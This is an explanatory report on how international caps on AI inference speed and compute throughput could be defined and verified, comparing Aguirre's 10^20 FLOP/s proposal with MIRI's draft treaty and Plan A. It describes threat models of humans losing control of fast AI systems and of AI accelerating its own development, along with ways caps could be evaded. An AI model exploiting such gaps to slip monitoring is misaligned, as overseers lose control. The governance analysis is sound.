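# Verifying international limits on AI inference speed and computing throughput

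## What inference speed and computing throughput are

An international limit on AI inference speed would be a rule agreed between states on how fast AI systems may run. No treaty sets such a limit today. The more familiar proposal is a limit on training, which restricts how large a model anyone may build. Whether a treaty could limit inference speed depends first on what "speed" means for a machine that writes text, what physically limits it, and which of several quantities an inspector could measure.

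### Weights, tokens and chips

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with text. Training is the computation that sets or changes the weights. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs, either for a person in a chat or for an agent, a program in which the model works through a task in many steps on its own. The model reads and writes tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks (SiliconANGLE, *Cerebras delivers blazing speed for OpenAI's new open-model*, 2025). On average, a token is somewhat shorter than a word.

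All of this happens on AI chips, which have units that do arithmetic and memory that holds the weights. A typical server contains eight chips. A large current rack contains 72, connected closely enough that they can work as one machine. A data centre is a building full of such racks.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A chip's rate depends on precision, the number of bits it uses for each number, because shorter numbers are quicker to process. Nvidia's H100 chip runs at about 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits. People who write about AI agreements use the H100 as a unit of computing capacity, so a site with the capacity of 1,000 of these chips has 1,000 H100-equivalents.

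### Three things that "speed" can mean

Speed per stream is the number of tokens a model generates per second in one conversation or as one agent. Users see it as the speed at which text appears on the screen.

Throughput is the total number of tokens or operations per second that a chip, rack or data centre handles across all streams. A service that answers a million people at once at reading pace has very high throughput but only modest speed per stream.

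FLOP/s measures the rate of the underlying arithmetic, whatever its purpose. The term can refer either to a chip's rated FLOP/s or to the FLOP/s it performs at a given moment. The rated figure is a property of the hardware, so anyone who can count the chips can add it up. The actual figure depends on how the chip is being used, so someone has to measure it.

A rate cap is an agreed upper limit on FLOP/s or tokens per second. It differs from a limit on total computation, such as a maximum number of FLOP for one training run. A machine under a rate cap can still do any amount of work if its owner waits long enough.

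### Two ceilings

A model normally writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. To produce the next one, the chip has to move the weights from memory into its arithmetic units and use them, and then do the whole thing again for the token after that. Memory delivers only so many bytes per second, a figure that engineers call its bandwidth. For a single conversation, then:

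speed per stream ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

Arithmetic sets the other ceiling. Every weight that takes part in producing a token costs one multiplication and one addition, which makes two FLOP. Chips in practice perform only a share of their rated arithmetic, and this share is their utilisation. For all conversations together:

throughput ≤ FLOP/s × utilisation ÷ (2 × active parameters)

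Active parameters are the weights that take part in producing a given token. In the simplest ("dense") models that means all of them.

Ege Erdil of the research institute Epoch AI puts the two together. In the simplest case that Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, considers, one chip serves a number of streams side by side, and the time per token is the larger of two times:

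time per token = max( p × N ÷ B , 2 × N × b ÷ C )

Here N is the number of weights, p the bytes per weight, B the memory bandwidth, b the number of streams and C the chip's FLOP/s. The first term is the time to read the weights, and the second is the time to do the arithmetic for all streams.

A dense model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 70 gigabytes. One H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes per second (consistent with Erdil's figure of roughly 24 milliseconds to read its full 80 gigabytes), so it can read all the weights about 48 times per second. This limits a single stream to about 48 tokens per second. The arithmetic ceiling is 990 trillion operations per second divided by 140 billion operations per token, or about 7,070 tokens per second.

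The two figures for the same chip differ by a factor of almost 150. When the chip serves a single conversation, its arithmetic units sit idle nearly all the time while data arrives from memory.

### Batching

The remedy is batching, in which the chip reads each weight once and uses it for many conversations. Ten conversations then get 48 tokens per second each, or 480 in total, with almost the same memory traffic as one. A hundred get about 4,800 in total. At 148 conversations, which Erdil derives as p × C ÷ (2 × B), the chip spends equal time on reading and arithmetic. Beyond that, adding conversations slows each one without raising the total, which stays at 7,070 tokens per second. With 296 conversations, each gets 24 tokens per second.

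On this account, batching does not slow any stream until the 148th. In real systems, batching slows them sooner. To make one stream faster than a single chip allows, the operator spreads the model over several chips, which read their shares of the weights in parallel. The chips then have to exchange partial results at every layer, and the amount of data they exchange grows with the number of streams. Fast service therefore requires small batches, which leave arithmetic capacity unused.

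The chip-industry analysts at SemiAnalysis compare the choice between high throughput and high speed per user to the choice between a bus and a race car. In one configuration in their *InferenceX Articles* (August 2026), raising the speed per user about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second, cut each chip's throughput to about a thirtieth, from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. Erdil calculates that if the network between chips had unlimited capacity, the fastest possible service would cost only about three times the minimum per token. He attributes the much wider range of real costs to limited network bandwidth.

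The operator makes this choice in software. SemiAnalysis describes services that send urgent requests to one group of chips and ordinary traffic to another, and can move capacity between the two as demand changes during the day. An inspector can work out a building's rated FLOP/s by counting its chips, but not how fast any one stream in it runs.

### Where the simple formulas go wrong

Neither formula accounts for the length of the conversation. The chip keeps a running record of the text so far (the KV cache) and has to read it, as well as the weights, for every new token. In the H100 example, only 10 gigabytes of memory remain for the records of all 148 conversations. Long inputs also delay the start of an answer. Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling* found that each additional stretch of input added more delay than the last for two GPT-5.6 models, and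 about the same delay as the last for two Claude models.

The throughput ceiling also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. The example stores weights at 8 bits and does the arithmetic at the 16-bit rate. The H100 can do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast, which would double the ceiling with no change in the hardware.

Low utilisation, by contrast, reduces throughput. Erdil's paper opens with a hypothetical service that runs at 15% of its rated arithmetic speed. At that level, the ceiling of 7,070 tokens per second in the example drops to about 1,060.

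Many large models are now "mixtures of experts", in which each token uses only a small part of the weights. GLM-5, a Chinese model with 744 billion weights, uses only about 42 gigabytes of weights per token at 8 bits, by SemiAnalysis' count, so a single stream can run almost 18 times as fast as in a dense model of that size. Batching reduces this advantage because different conversations use different experts. If each token uses one expert in sixteen, chosen at random, Erdil's formula implies that a batch of 64 streams uses about 98% of the experts at every step.

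Spreading a model over more chips raises the speed of a stream only up to a point, because the chips spend more and more of their time waiting for each other. Erdil calculates the best case for short conversations on H100s. The 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 peaks at 234 tokens per second on 26 chips, and the 8-billion-weight version at 966 on 11 chips. Larger models are slower and need more chips to reach their peak. GPT-3 peaks at 148 tokens per second on 42 chips, Google's PaLM-540B at 86 on 79 chips, and GPT-4, if an unofficial account of its design is right, at 56 on 173 chips.

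Adding chips beyond these numbers makes the stream slower. As a rule of thumb for dense models, the time per token grows with the square root of the number of weights. So 48 tokens per second is the maximum for one chip and is little help in estimating how fast a 70-billion-weight model can run on a rack.

Real machines also fall short of the memory ceiling, even when the whole machine serves one stream. An eight-chip server of Nvidia's B200 generation can read 64 trillion bytes per second. According to SemiAnalysis, that would allow 3,047 tokens per second for GLM-5 at 4 bits per weight, and half as many at 8 bits. The best measured result at 8 bits was 494, about a third of the ceiling. SemiAnalysis attributes the shortfall to the time chips lose starting and synchronising thousands of small programs. Specialised software achieved the 494 on standard chips, while the best conventional software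 reached 136 at the same precision. The formulas also assume that each pass through the weights produces one token, but some software produces more.

### How fast systems run in late 2026

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measures the speed of commercial AI services as customers experience it. On 4 November 2026, its *LLM Leaderboard* showed the leading models generating about 50 to 140 tokens per second, depending on the model and its settings. Even the slowest of these models produces text more than ten times as fast as people speak, which is about two or three words per second.

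Inference speed depends heavily on hardware. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis compared sixteen providers of the same open model, gpt-oss-120b, and found that the fastest was about thirty times faster than the slowest. The top three all use chips built for inference. Cerebras, the fastest, makes a processor the size of a silicon wafer and keeps the model's weights in memory on the wafer. SemiAnalysis puts that memory's bandwidth at 21,000 trillion bytes per second, about 6,000 times that of an H100, so the machine's speed is limited mainly by delays other than reading from memory.

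| What ran | Tokens per second, one stream | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (max setting) | 67 | Artificial Analysis |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 89 | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 94 | Artificial Analysis |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | Artificial Analysis |
| Mercury 2.5 | 1,178 | Artificial Analysis |
| Celeris-1 (fastest on the list) | 1,581 | Artificial Analysis |
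| gpt-oss-120b on Groq chips | 473 | Artificial Analysis |
| gpt-oss-120b on SambaNova chips | 701 | Artificial Analysis |
| gpt-oss-120b on Cerebras chips | 1,647 | Artificial Analysis |
| GLM-5 on eight Nvidia B200 chips | 494 | SemiAnalysis |

Vendors' own figures are higher. Cerebras claimed about 3,000 tokens per second for gpt-oss-120b when the model came out in August 2025, nearly double what Artificial Analysis measured a year later. The company also says it runs OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second (Er, 2026, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*). If that is right, customers who pay for it can already get models near the frontier at about ten times the usual speed.

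The usual reference for throughput is MLPerf, a set of tests that the industry consortium MLCommons runs and in which manufacturers enter their own machines. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform* reports that four racks with a total of 288 Nvidia GB300 chips produced 2.49 million tokens per second on the model DeepSeek-R1 when all the work was available in advance. When requests arrived at random and had to meet a time limit, the same chips produced 1.56 million, more than a third less.

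One 72-chip rack of the newer Vera Rubin generation reached 1.18 million tokens per second on that model in Nvidia's *AI Inference* results, or about 16,400 per chip. The GB300 entry in the same table reached 9,400 per chip. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* reports Nvidia's claim of a 2.5- to 3.7-fold gain between the generations, along with a rise in power draw from 1,400 to 2,300 watts per chip.

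### What it means to verify a limit

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, describes verification as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party". It lists the size and speed of inference computing among the things that states might want to verify. It favours computing as the object of inspection because chips are physical, detectable and countable, unlike data and algorithms. It reports expert estimates for verification hardware that rival states could rely on, ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

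Work in this field distinguishes the prover, which has to show that it complies, from the verifier, which checks. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) set out a simple procedure in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* and tried it on a small cluster. The verifier proposes a numerical limit, in their case on network traffic between servers, and the prover may argue for a different one if its legitimate work needs it. The prover then installs the verifier's monitoring software and vouches that it covers every link and that nobody has altered the readings. Finally, the verifier compares the readings with the limit.

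Any such check can raise a false alarm against an honest prover or miss a breach. In the trial, permitted inference stayed under the limit except when a server first loaded its model, which sent traffic well over. The monitor took a reading every 15 seconds and the researchers averaged the readings over five minutes, so short bursts did not show up in the averages. A small percentage error can also amount to many chips. If a verifier can establish a country's capacity of 100,000 H100-equivalents only to within 5%, the uncertainty is 5,000 H100-equivalents. By the arithmetic above, those could generate up to 35 million tokens per second with a 70-billion-weight model.

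Proposals for verifying these limits use several tools. An interconnect limit caps the data that may pass between groups of chips each second. A network tap is a device that records or fingerprints the data entering and leaving a group of chips. Replay reruns a recorded sample of work to check that the declared program produced the declared output. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a computation ran as stated, and it doesn't reveal the secret inputs. Some proposals aim only for inference-only verification, which checks that chips run approved models and do not train new ones. None of these tools addresses undeclared computing, meaning chips or data centres not disclosed to the verifier, or growth in algorithmic efficiency, the amount of useful output that a given amount of computation yields.

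### Which quantity, and per what

A treaty that simply capped "AI speed" would be ambiguous. The chips in SemiAnalysis' example can serve each user at 25 tokens per second while producing 5,900 tokens per second per chip, or serve each user at 260 while producing 200 per chip. A cap of 100 tokens per second per user would prohibit only the second setting, while a cap of 1,000 tokens per second per chip would prohibit only the first. A cap on rated FLOP/s would treat both settings the same, because the chips are the same.

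Tokens have other drawbacks as a unit. An H100 could in theory write about 62,000 tokens per second with an 8-billion-weight model and 7,070 with a 70-billion-weight one, so a cap in tokens alone would restrict small models most. The drafters would also have to decide whether to count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. Reading is much faster per token because the chip can process a whole input in parallel. Models also differ in how many tokens they use for a task. MiniMax-M3.1-Flash and K2 Horizon 375B ran at almost the same speed in early November, 129 and 123 tokens per second. By 23 November, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* had switched to ranking models by minutes per task, and they took 17.6 and 3.9 minutes.

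FLOP/s avoids some of this but also needs careful definition. *Article II*, part of a draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence, counts operations either as their 16-bit equivalent or as the raw total in whatever format the chip uses, whichever is higher. This stops an operator from shrinking the count by changing precision. The draft also defines an H100-equivalent as exactly 990 trillion FLOP/s.

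A limit must also specify the unit it applies to. A limit per stream does not restrict the number of streams, so one H100 generating 48 tokens per second per stream can run 148 agents at once, and a data centre can run millions. A limit per system requires a definition of a system, since one copy of a model may occupy a single chip or 173. The draft treaty uses the "covered chip cluster", which is any set of chips that totals more than 16 H100-equivalents and meets at least one of three conditions: the chips are in the same place, they have more than 25 gigabits per second of bandwidth between servers, or they are networked to work together. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building therefore count as a cluster even if they are not connected to each other.

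A limit per site is easier to inspect, but an owner can add capacity without breaking it by building more sites. A limit per country prevents this, but a national total is only as accurate as the list of chips used to calculate it. One proposed cap, 10^20 FLOP/s, equals the rated throughput of about 101,000 H100s. The limit also needs to specify an averaging period. If it applies to a monthly mean, a data centre can run at ten times the permitted rate for three days and still comply by standing idle for the other twenty-seven.

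## The case for capping how fast AI systems may run

The proposed cap of 10^20 FLOP/s comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physics professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. He published the first version of his argument in November 2023. In *Close the Gates*, Aguirre (2024) called for an indefinite hard limit on the computation used to train a neural network and a limit on how fast it runs. The expanded version, *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025), proposes in its section *How to not build AGI* that these limits start at 10^27 FLOP in total and 10^20 FLOP/s. Governments could adjust both later.

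Aguirre wants the caps to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, which he defines as AI that far outperforms the combined expertise of humanity. He doesn't claim that they would prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that matches top human experts at essentially all cognitive tasks. He calls a limit on computation a blunt tool because computation is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Unless the limit is quite low, he expects it to allow systems powerful enough to disrupt society. He wants liability law and licensing to deal with those systems.

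### Why a training cap would not be enough

On this view, even if every developer stayed below the training limit, a permitted model could become dangerous because of how its owner runs it.

One worry is that people may lose control of AI systems that work much faster than they do. Aguirre asks the reader to imagine running a large company in which everyone else works a hundred times as fast. A good chief executive normally keeps track of the big picture without following everything, but Aguirre doubts that one could keep up at that speed. He connects this to Ashby's law of requisite variety, the principle that a controller needs roughly as many knobs and dials as the thing it controls has degrees of freedom. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company or an army whose rivals let fast AI systems make decisions has to do the same, until the human in charge only clicks to approve.

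Computation at inference can also partly substitute for training. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models reason at length before they answer, and on some tasks they perform better with more computation. A cap on training does not prevent these gains, because a model's owner can let it reason for longer without training it further.

Copies of a model can also divide up work, check each other's answers and communicate at machine speed. Aguirre describes feedback loops in which AI speeds up its own development, from building data centres, which takes years, to AI systems writing their own tools, which takes days or weeks. In the loop he calls "network self-improvement", groups of AI systems develop something like social institutions within hours to weeks. He names the inference rate as its limiting factor. In 2025 he listed the loop's status as "unknown", so this part of the case was a conjecture, but it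 explains why his rate limit applies to a whole system of connected networks and other software.

The chief executive's problem is the speed of each stream. The other two arguments concern the total computation a system performs per second, so a cap in FLOP/s fits them much better than it fits the first.

### How the counting works

The definitions in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* begin with the "compute causal graph" of a single AI model output, such as an answer. This graph is the set of all digital computations whose results, if different, could have changed the output. It includes the inference that produced the output, the model's training, the preparation of its training data and any computation that went into the input. If part of the input came from another AI model, the graph extends into that model's history, and so on back to the point where a human made a significant change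 to the input. When it is unclear whether an earlier computation had any influence, it counts.

The caps use quantities defined from this graph:

- Training Compute is all the computation in the causal graph of the neural network itself, including fine-tuning (further training of a finished model).
- Output Compute is all the computation in the causal graph of one output, including the Training Compute of every network involved.
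- Inference Compute Rate is the growth in Output Compute from one output to the next, divided by the time between them.

As a formula:

inference compute rate = (Output Compute of new output − Output Compute of previous output) ÷ time between them

The backward count includes some computing that ordinary accounting misses. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Under these definitions, the small model's total includes the large model's training. The total excludes versions that people tried and discarded on their own judgement.

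The total cap can also restrict running a model, because the chapter counts all the computation that goes into an output, including training, toward the 10^27 FLOP limit. Suppose a model is trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and then runs as an agent at the full 10^20 FLOP/s, with every step depending on the steps before. It would use up the remaining 5 × 10^26 FLOP in five million seconds, or 58 days, and would then have to stop unless a person significantly changed its input. The appendixes, however, describe the same 10^27 FLOP as a limit on training, which would let the agent run forever, so a treaty would have to specify which reading applies.

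### What 10^20 FLOP/s permits

A model with 100 billion active parameters needs 200 billion FLOP per token, so a system at the cap (101,000 H100-equivalents) could generate up to 500 million tokens per second. If the cap applied to the chips' rated speed and the chips ran at 15% utilisation, the system would generate 75 million tokens per second.

The number of chips the cap allows also depends on the numerical precision assumed. Keep the Future Human equates 10^18 FLOP/s, the level at which operators would have to start reporting, with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The H100 figure is right at 16-bit precision, the essay's standard. The B200 figure implies 10^16 FLOP/s per chip, which a B200 reaches only at much lower precision. At 16 bits it performs a little over 2 × 10^15. The cap itself therefore allows about 10,000 B200s by the essay's conversion, but about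 44,000 at 16 bits.

An operator at the cap can divide the 500 million tokens per second in many ways. For comparison, Aguirre takes the pace of human thought to be 7 tokens per second.

| Speed per stream (tokens per second) | Multiple of human pace | Streams that one system could run |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 71 million |
| 100 | 14 | 5 million |
| 700 | 100 | 710,000 |
| 1,500 | 214 | 330,000 |

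All four rows comply with the cap. A single stream at 1,500 tokens per second needs 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, which is less than a third of what one H100 can do and about 1/330,000 of the cap. So the cap limits how large a system can be, but puts almost no limit on the speed of each stream.

The third row points to a weakness in the proposal. As a "bare baseline" for superintelligence, Aguirre suggests many AGIs, each more capable than the best human expert, running at 100 times human speed. In a note, he recalls a phrase about a country of a million geniuses from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. The cap would allow 710,000 such copies of a model with 100 billion active parameters, or a million if the model had 71 billion. If someone trained an AGI of that size with less than 10^27 FLOP, the rate cap at its starting value would not prevent this scenario. The proposal would therefore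 rely almost entirely on the training cap to prevent it.

### Where the number comes from

Keep the Future Human sets the training limit at 10^27 FLOP because that was more than anyone had used to train an AI system when the essay appeared. It adds that a higher or lower limit might prove justified. It gives no such reason for the 10^20 limit, though some of its other figures nearly provide one.

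The first is the computing speed that lets a model keep up with a human at reading and writing text. Aguirre puts it at 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s, so the cap would be 10,000 to 100,000 times human pace. He multiplies 7 tokens per second by 560 trillion FLOP per token, a leaked figure for GPT-4. Most likely somebody wrote trillion for billion in that figure, because at two FLOP per active parameter it implies 280 trillion active parameters, while the essay refers to models with "up to trillions" of weights. With 560 billion FLOP per token, human pace takes only about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and the cap is 25 million times as high. The 2025 version also gives a lower estimate, 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, based on Meta's Llama model with 405 billion weights. This is still about fifty times what the two-FLOP rule gives, although low utilisation could explain part of the gap.

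Another of Aguirre's estimates leads to the same figure as the cap. He estimates that o3 used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in the ARC-AGI reasoning test. A competent human needs 10 to 100 seconds per puzzle, so o3 would have needed roughly 10^20 FLOP/s to keep pace. Aguirre does not link this figure to the cap, but if he had it in mind, the cap is the computing speed at which the best reasoning system of late 2024 could solve such puzzles as quickly as a person. The estimate may contain the same mistake, however, because at 560 billion FLOP per token even the lower figure amounts to almost two billion tokens per puzzle.

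The cap of 10^20 FLOP/s may instead be the size of cluster that could carry out the largest permitted training run, 10^27 FLOP, in about four months (116 days). The reporting thresholds of 10^25 FLOP and 10^18 FLOP/s have the same ratio, and for those the essay does note that the cluster would reach the training figure in several months.

*Close the Gates* notes that very rough estimates also put the human brain's capacity at 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. The forum post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* uses 10^15 per person, which makes the cap equal to the capacity of 100,000 people. The post argues that throughput is a more sensible measure of machine cognition than a chip's clock speed, which supports expressing the limit in FLOP/s. However, it compares all the AI in the world with all of humanity, which it puts at 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s. Eighty thousand separate systems could legally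 match that total by each running at the cap.

### What a cap on speed per stream would have to say

The chief executive's problem calls for a different rule, a cap on tokens per second in any one stream. Keep the Future Human mentions a "speed limit" built into chips that would keep a model below a set inference speed, but does not specify that speed.

Choosing the speed limit is the easy part, but it is still contentious. A limit of 7 tokens per second, which is human pace, would ban all the leading commercial models. A limit of 700 tokens per second, a hundred times human pace, would allow them but ban the gpt-oss-120b services of Cerebras and SambaNova, though SambaNova's exceeds that limit by only one token per second.

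A cap on tokens per second would have to specify which tokens count. Reasoning models write a great deal that users never see, and an agent may spend hours producing text that no human reads, so a cap on visible text alone would miss the activity that worries its supporters. The rule would also need to cover software that produces several tokens in one pass, and to allow for the fact that models divide text into tokens of different lengths. A limit in characters per second might be fairer. Exempting models below some level of training compute would avoid restricting harmless small ones, such as fast autocomplete programs.

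Parallel work is harder to deal with. If an agent has ten approaches to a problem and each takes an hour, one stream needs ten hours to try them all, while ten streams running at the same speed need only one. To anyone waiting for the result or trying to supervise the work, the system has become ten times as fast. Not every task can be sped up this way, because some steps have to wait for earlier ones. Still, a limit on the speed of each stream needs a second limit on how many streams may work on the same task, and to write that second limit, drafters need to define what counts as one system.

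### Where one system ends

In a chat service with a million unrelated users, no user's answer depends on what the others asked, so under the definition each conversation has its own causal graph and its own rate. A conversation running at 100 tokens per second on a model with 100 billion active parameters has a rate of 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, one five-millionth of the cap. But the appendixes also suggest approximating the Inference Compute Rate of a network in steady use by the total speed of the cluster that runs it. By this method, the service breaks the cap once its cluster exceeds 101,000 H100-equivalents. The definition and the approximation differ by a factor equal to the number of conversations.

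If thousands of agents exchange messages about a common project, their later outputs depend on each other's work, so their computation counts together under the definition. Ten thousand agents running at 100 tokens per second each use a total of 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, a five-hundredth of the cap. With a model of this size, the choice of which agents to count together affects compliance only when there are about five million of them.

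The argument matters at the scale of data centres. Two centres with 60,000 H100-equivalents each would be well under the cap individually, but together they would reach about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s and exceed it. If the agents in one centre send their findings to the other once a day, the first token that depends on the message adds a day of the sending centre's work to its history, about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the previous token appeared a hundredth of a second earlier, the formula gives a rate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP/s, five million times the cap. Averaged over the day, the rate is only a fifth above the cap. The definition needs an averaging period but doesn't specify one.

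Reading has a similar effect. When a model first reads a paragraph that another model wrote, the compute used to train the other model is added to the reader's Output Compute. Ten unrelated models, each trained with 10^26 FLOP, would reach the total cap just by conversing. Copies of one model avoid this because they share a single training history. The problem is worse for a model that browses the web, because its operator can't trace which pages AI wrote. Aguirre himself doubts that anyone can know how much of the internet AI has written. Human editing resets the count only if the change is "significant", and the appendixes do not specify whether a minor correction qualifies.

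Keep the Future Human presents this as one example of how to tally the "ground truth" and leaves the technical standard to bodies such as the US standards institute NIST. Operators would start with quarterly good-faith estimates and only later have to attach a cryptographically attested figure to each output.

The draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website draws the boundary around hardware instead. Its threshold of 25 gigabits per second between servers is of little use for agents that exchange text, because text takes so little bandwidth. At about four bytes per token, a system running at Aguirre's cap of 500 million tokens per second would produce only 16 gigabits per second, so its agents could share everything they write and stay below the threshold. The draft's clause on chips networked to work together would cover such agents, but an inspector would have to judge what the connection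 is for.

### From a US pause to an international agency

Keep the Future Human sketches how the caps could come into force. In the first step, which covers only training, the US executive branch would cite national security and ask companies to halt any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request would extend to foreign companies that do business in the United States or use chips made there. The United States would also urge other countries to follow, and warn that it may lift the pause if they refuse.

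Under the plan, the United States adds registration and licensing within about a year. Companies register training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Chip makers build controls into their hardware and its software, and tightly connected clusters capable of 10^18 FLOP/s need regular permission to keep running from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips. The cluster sends the governor measurements along with its requests for more computation. This is the plan's first restriction on running AI systems, and its threshold is a hundredth of the eventual cap.

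The United States, China and any other countries that make advanced chips then negotiate an agreement and set up an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members require their chip makers to meet standards at least as strict as the American ones, and use export controls to keep high-end hardware from countries that stay out. Eventually the hardware sends reports directly to the agency as well as to its owner. The agency and member states agree on legally binding limits, which the agency can lower to compensate for better algorithms or raise if developers can prove their systems safe.

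Any model that exceeds either cap falls into the plan's highest risk tier, where training and deployment are prohibited until there is international agreement to lift the cap. To reward developers who stay well below the caps, the plan would apply ordinary liability rules to models under a threshold at least ten times lower. To qualify, a developer would only have to supply credible estimates of training compute and maximum inference rate.

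Keep the Future Human argues that verification would require only a handful of large companies to cooperate, because few firms make the relevant chips. It concedes that such a system would raise objections about privacy and surveillance, and that progress in chips and algorithms would gradually make the caps less effective.

### Rate limits in other proposals

Most related drafts set their numerical limits on training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that advocates an international halt to advanced AI development, has published an example agreement. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes a "Strict Threshold" slightly below the roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1. A training run of that size would cost around a million dollars. MIRI would rather restrict capabilities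 directly, but nobody knows a model's capabilities until it exists, and by then it may be impossible to contain. This reasoning doesn't apply to a rate cap, which limits a model that already exists and is running.

Aguirre also endorses *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, though he expects it to require even more political will than his own. *Keep the Future Human* describes it as more centralised, because it would channel all frontier AI development through one international body and rely on outright prohibitions instead of graduated limits.

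The brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board does not propose a cap. It lists speed among the things to verify, but it means the speed of "compute resources", which is closer to a cluster's FLOP/s than to the tokens per second of a conversation. The brief gives the independent assessment of the Board's scientists and does not necessarily reflect the views of the United Nations. The scientists think it is possible now, or will be soon, to verify the amount of computing and how operators divide it between training and inference. The reporting system they discuss would begin with large training runs. Developers would notify a government or an international body, and computing providers would check the notification before granting access. For existing chips, the scientists suggest add-on power meters and bandwidth monitors, which cannot show what happens inside a computation. A verifier with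 only those readings would struggle to tell one very fast stream of tokens from a thousand slow ones.

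## The case for limiting training and chips while leaving inference free

Many people who want a binding agreement on AI would restrict training and track chips, but let companies keep running existing models as fast as the hardware allows. MIRI has published a full draft of such an agreement, and the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and plans for advanced AI, has published a scenario that runs to 2040. Both rest on the view that the danger comes mostly from models that haven't been trained yet, while most of the present benefit comes from running existing ones.

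### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The halt would last until, for example, alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) had a several-year record of success. States that broke the agreement would first face sanctions, and other countries could go further to disrupt their projects.

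The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. A companion text, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, adds a limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which includes any further training of a model that predates the treaty. A company could therefore keep running its current models but improve them only a little. For runs in the monitored range, it would have to hand over its training code in advance and give inspectors supervised access to the data.

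Neither text sets a rate cap. The companion treaty bans deploying superintelligence by any means, but its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes anything that does not change a model's weights, such as prompting. Letting a model reason for longer before it answers therefore also falls outside the definition.

The rules on chips are stricter. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and move it into a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Smaller sets could stay where they are, as long as nobody combined them into a larger cluster or used them for prohibited training. The treaty's drafters call their numbers guesses and note that 16 chips is twice the number the book had described as clearly safe.

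The chip limit and the training limits fit together reasonably well. At full rated speed, 16 H100-equivalents perform 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s and would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, 10^23 in 73 days and 10^24 in two years. An unmonitored cluster of the largest permitted size could break the approval rule quickly but would take a long time to break the ban, and even longer at realistic utilisation.

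Monitoring inside the declared facilities starts with determining whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones. Inspectors would initially need ongoing physical access. Scher and colleagues want the coalition to develop tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips, which would allow more uses with fewer inspections.

They also reluctantly want to restrict research. By the estimate they use, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds every year. After three years at that rate, 16 chips could do what takes 432 today. A single invention can bring a larger reduction at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

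### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, July 2026) uses a story to recommend a US-China deal called Plan A. In the story, according to the group's announcement, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and the two governments deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each can destroy the other's AI computing.

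The chips go into registered data centres called whitesites. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes auditors who check that the monitoring equipment at these sites is in place and that nobody has tampered with it. Other auditors in the chip factories make sure that new chips go to whitesites. The aim is for each government to be confident that at least 98.5% of the other's chips are in places it can audit. *Additional research for plan a* reports "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects.

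At first the parties would verify only that the whitesites run permitted models and train nothing. Once they had methods for checking training, developers could train again within agreed limits. Unlike MIRI's draft, Plan A lets AI systems become more capable step by step under supervision. *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* points out that its authors expect powerful AI to help solve alignment and governance problems, and that a shutdown may be safer if they are wrong.

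The later stages do little to limit the number of AIs in use. According to a brief outside summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), scaling is rapid in the early 2030s, then pauses in the mid-2030s at models as capable as a human genius while researchers work on alignment. After that, millions of such AIs go into use. The pause depends on how capable the models are, not how fast they run. Any ceiling on the number of copies in the last stage would have to be in the millions.

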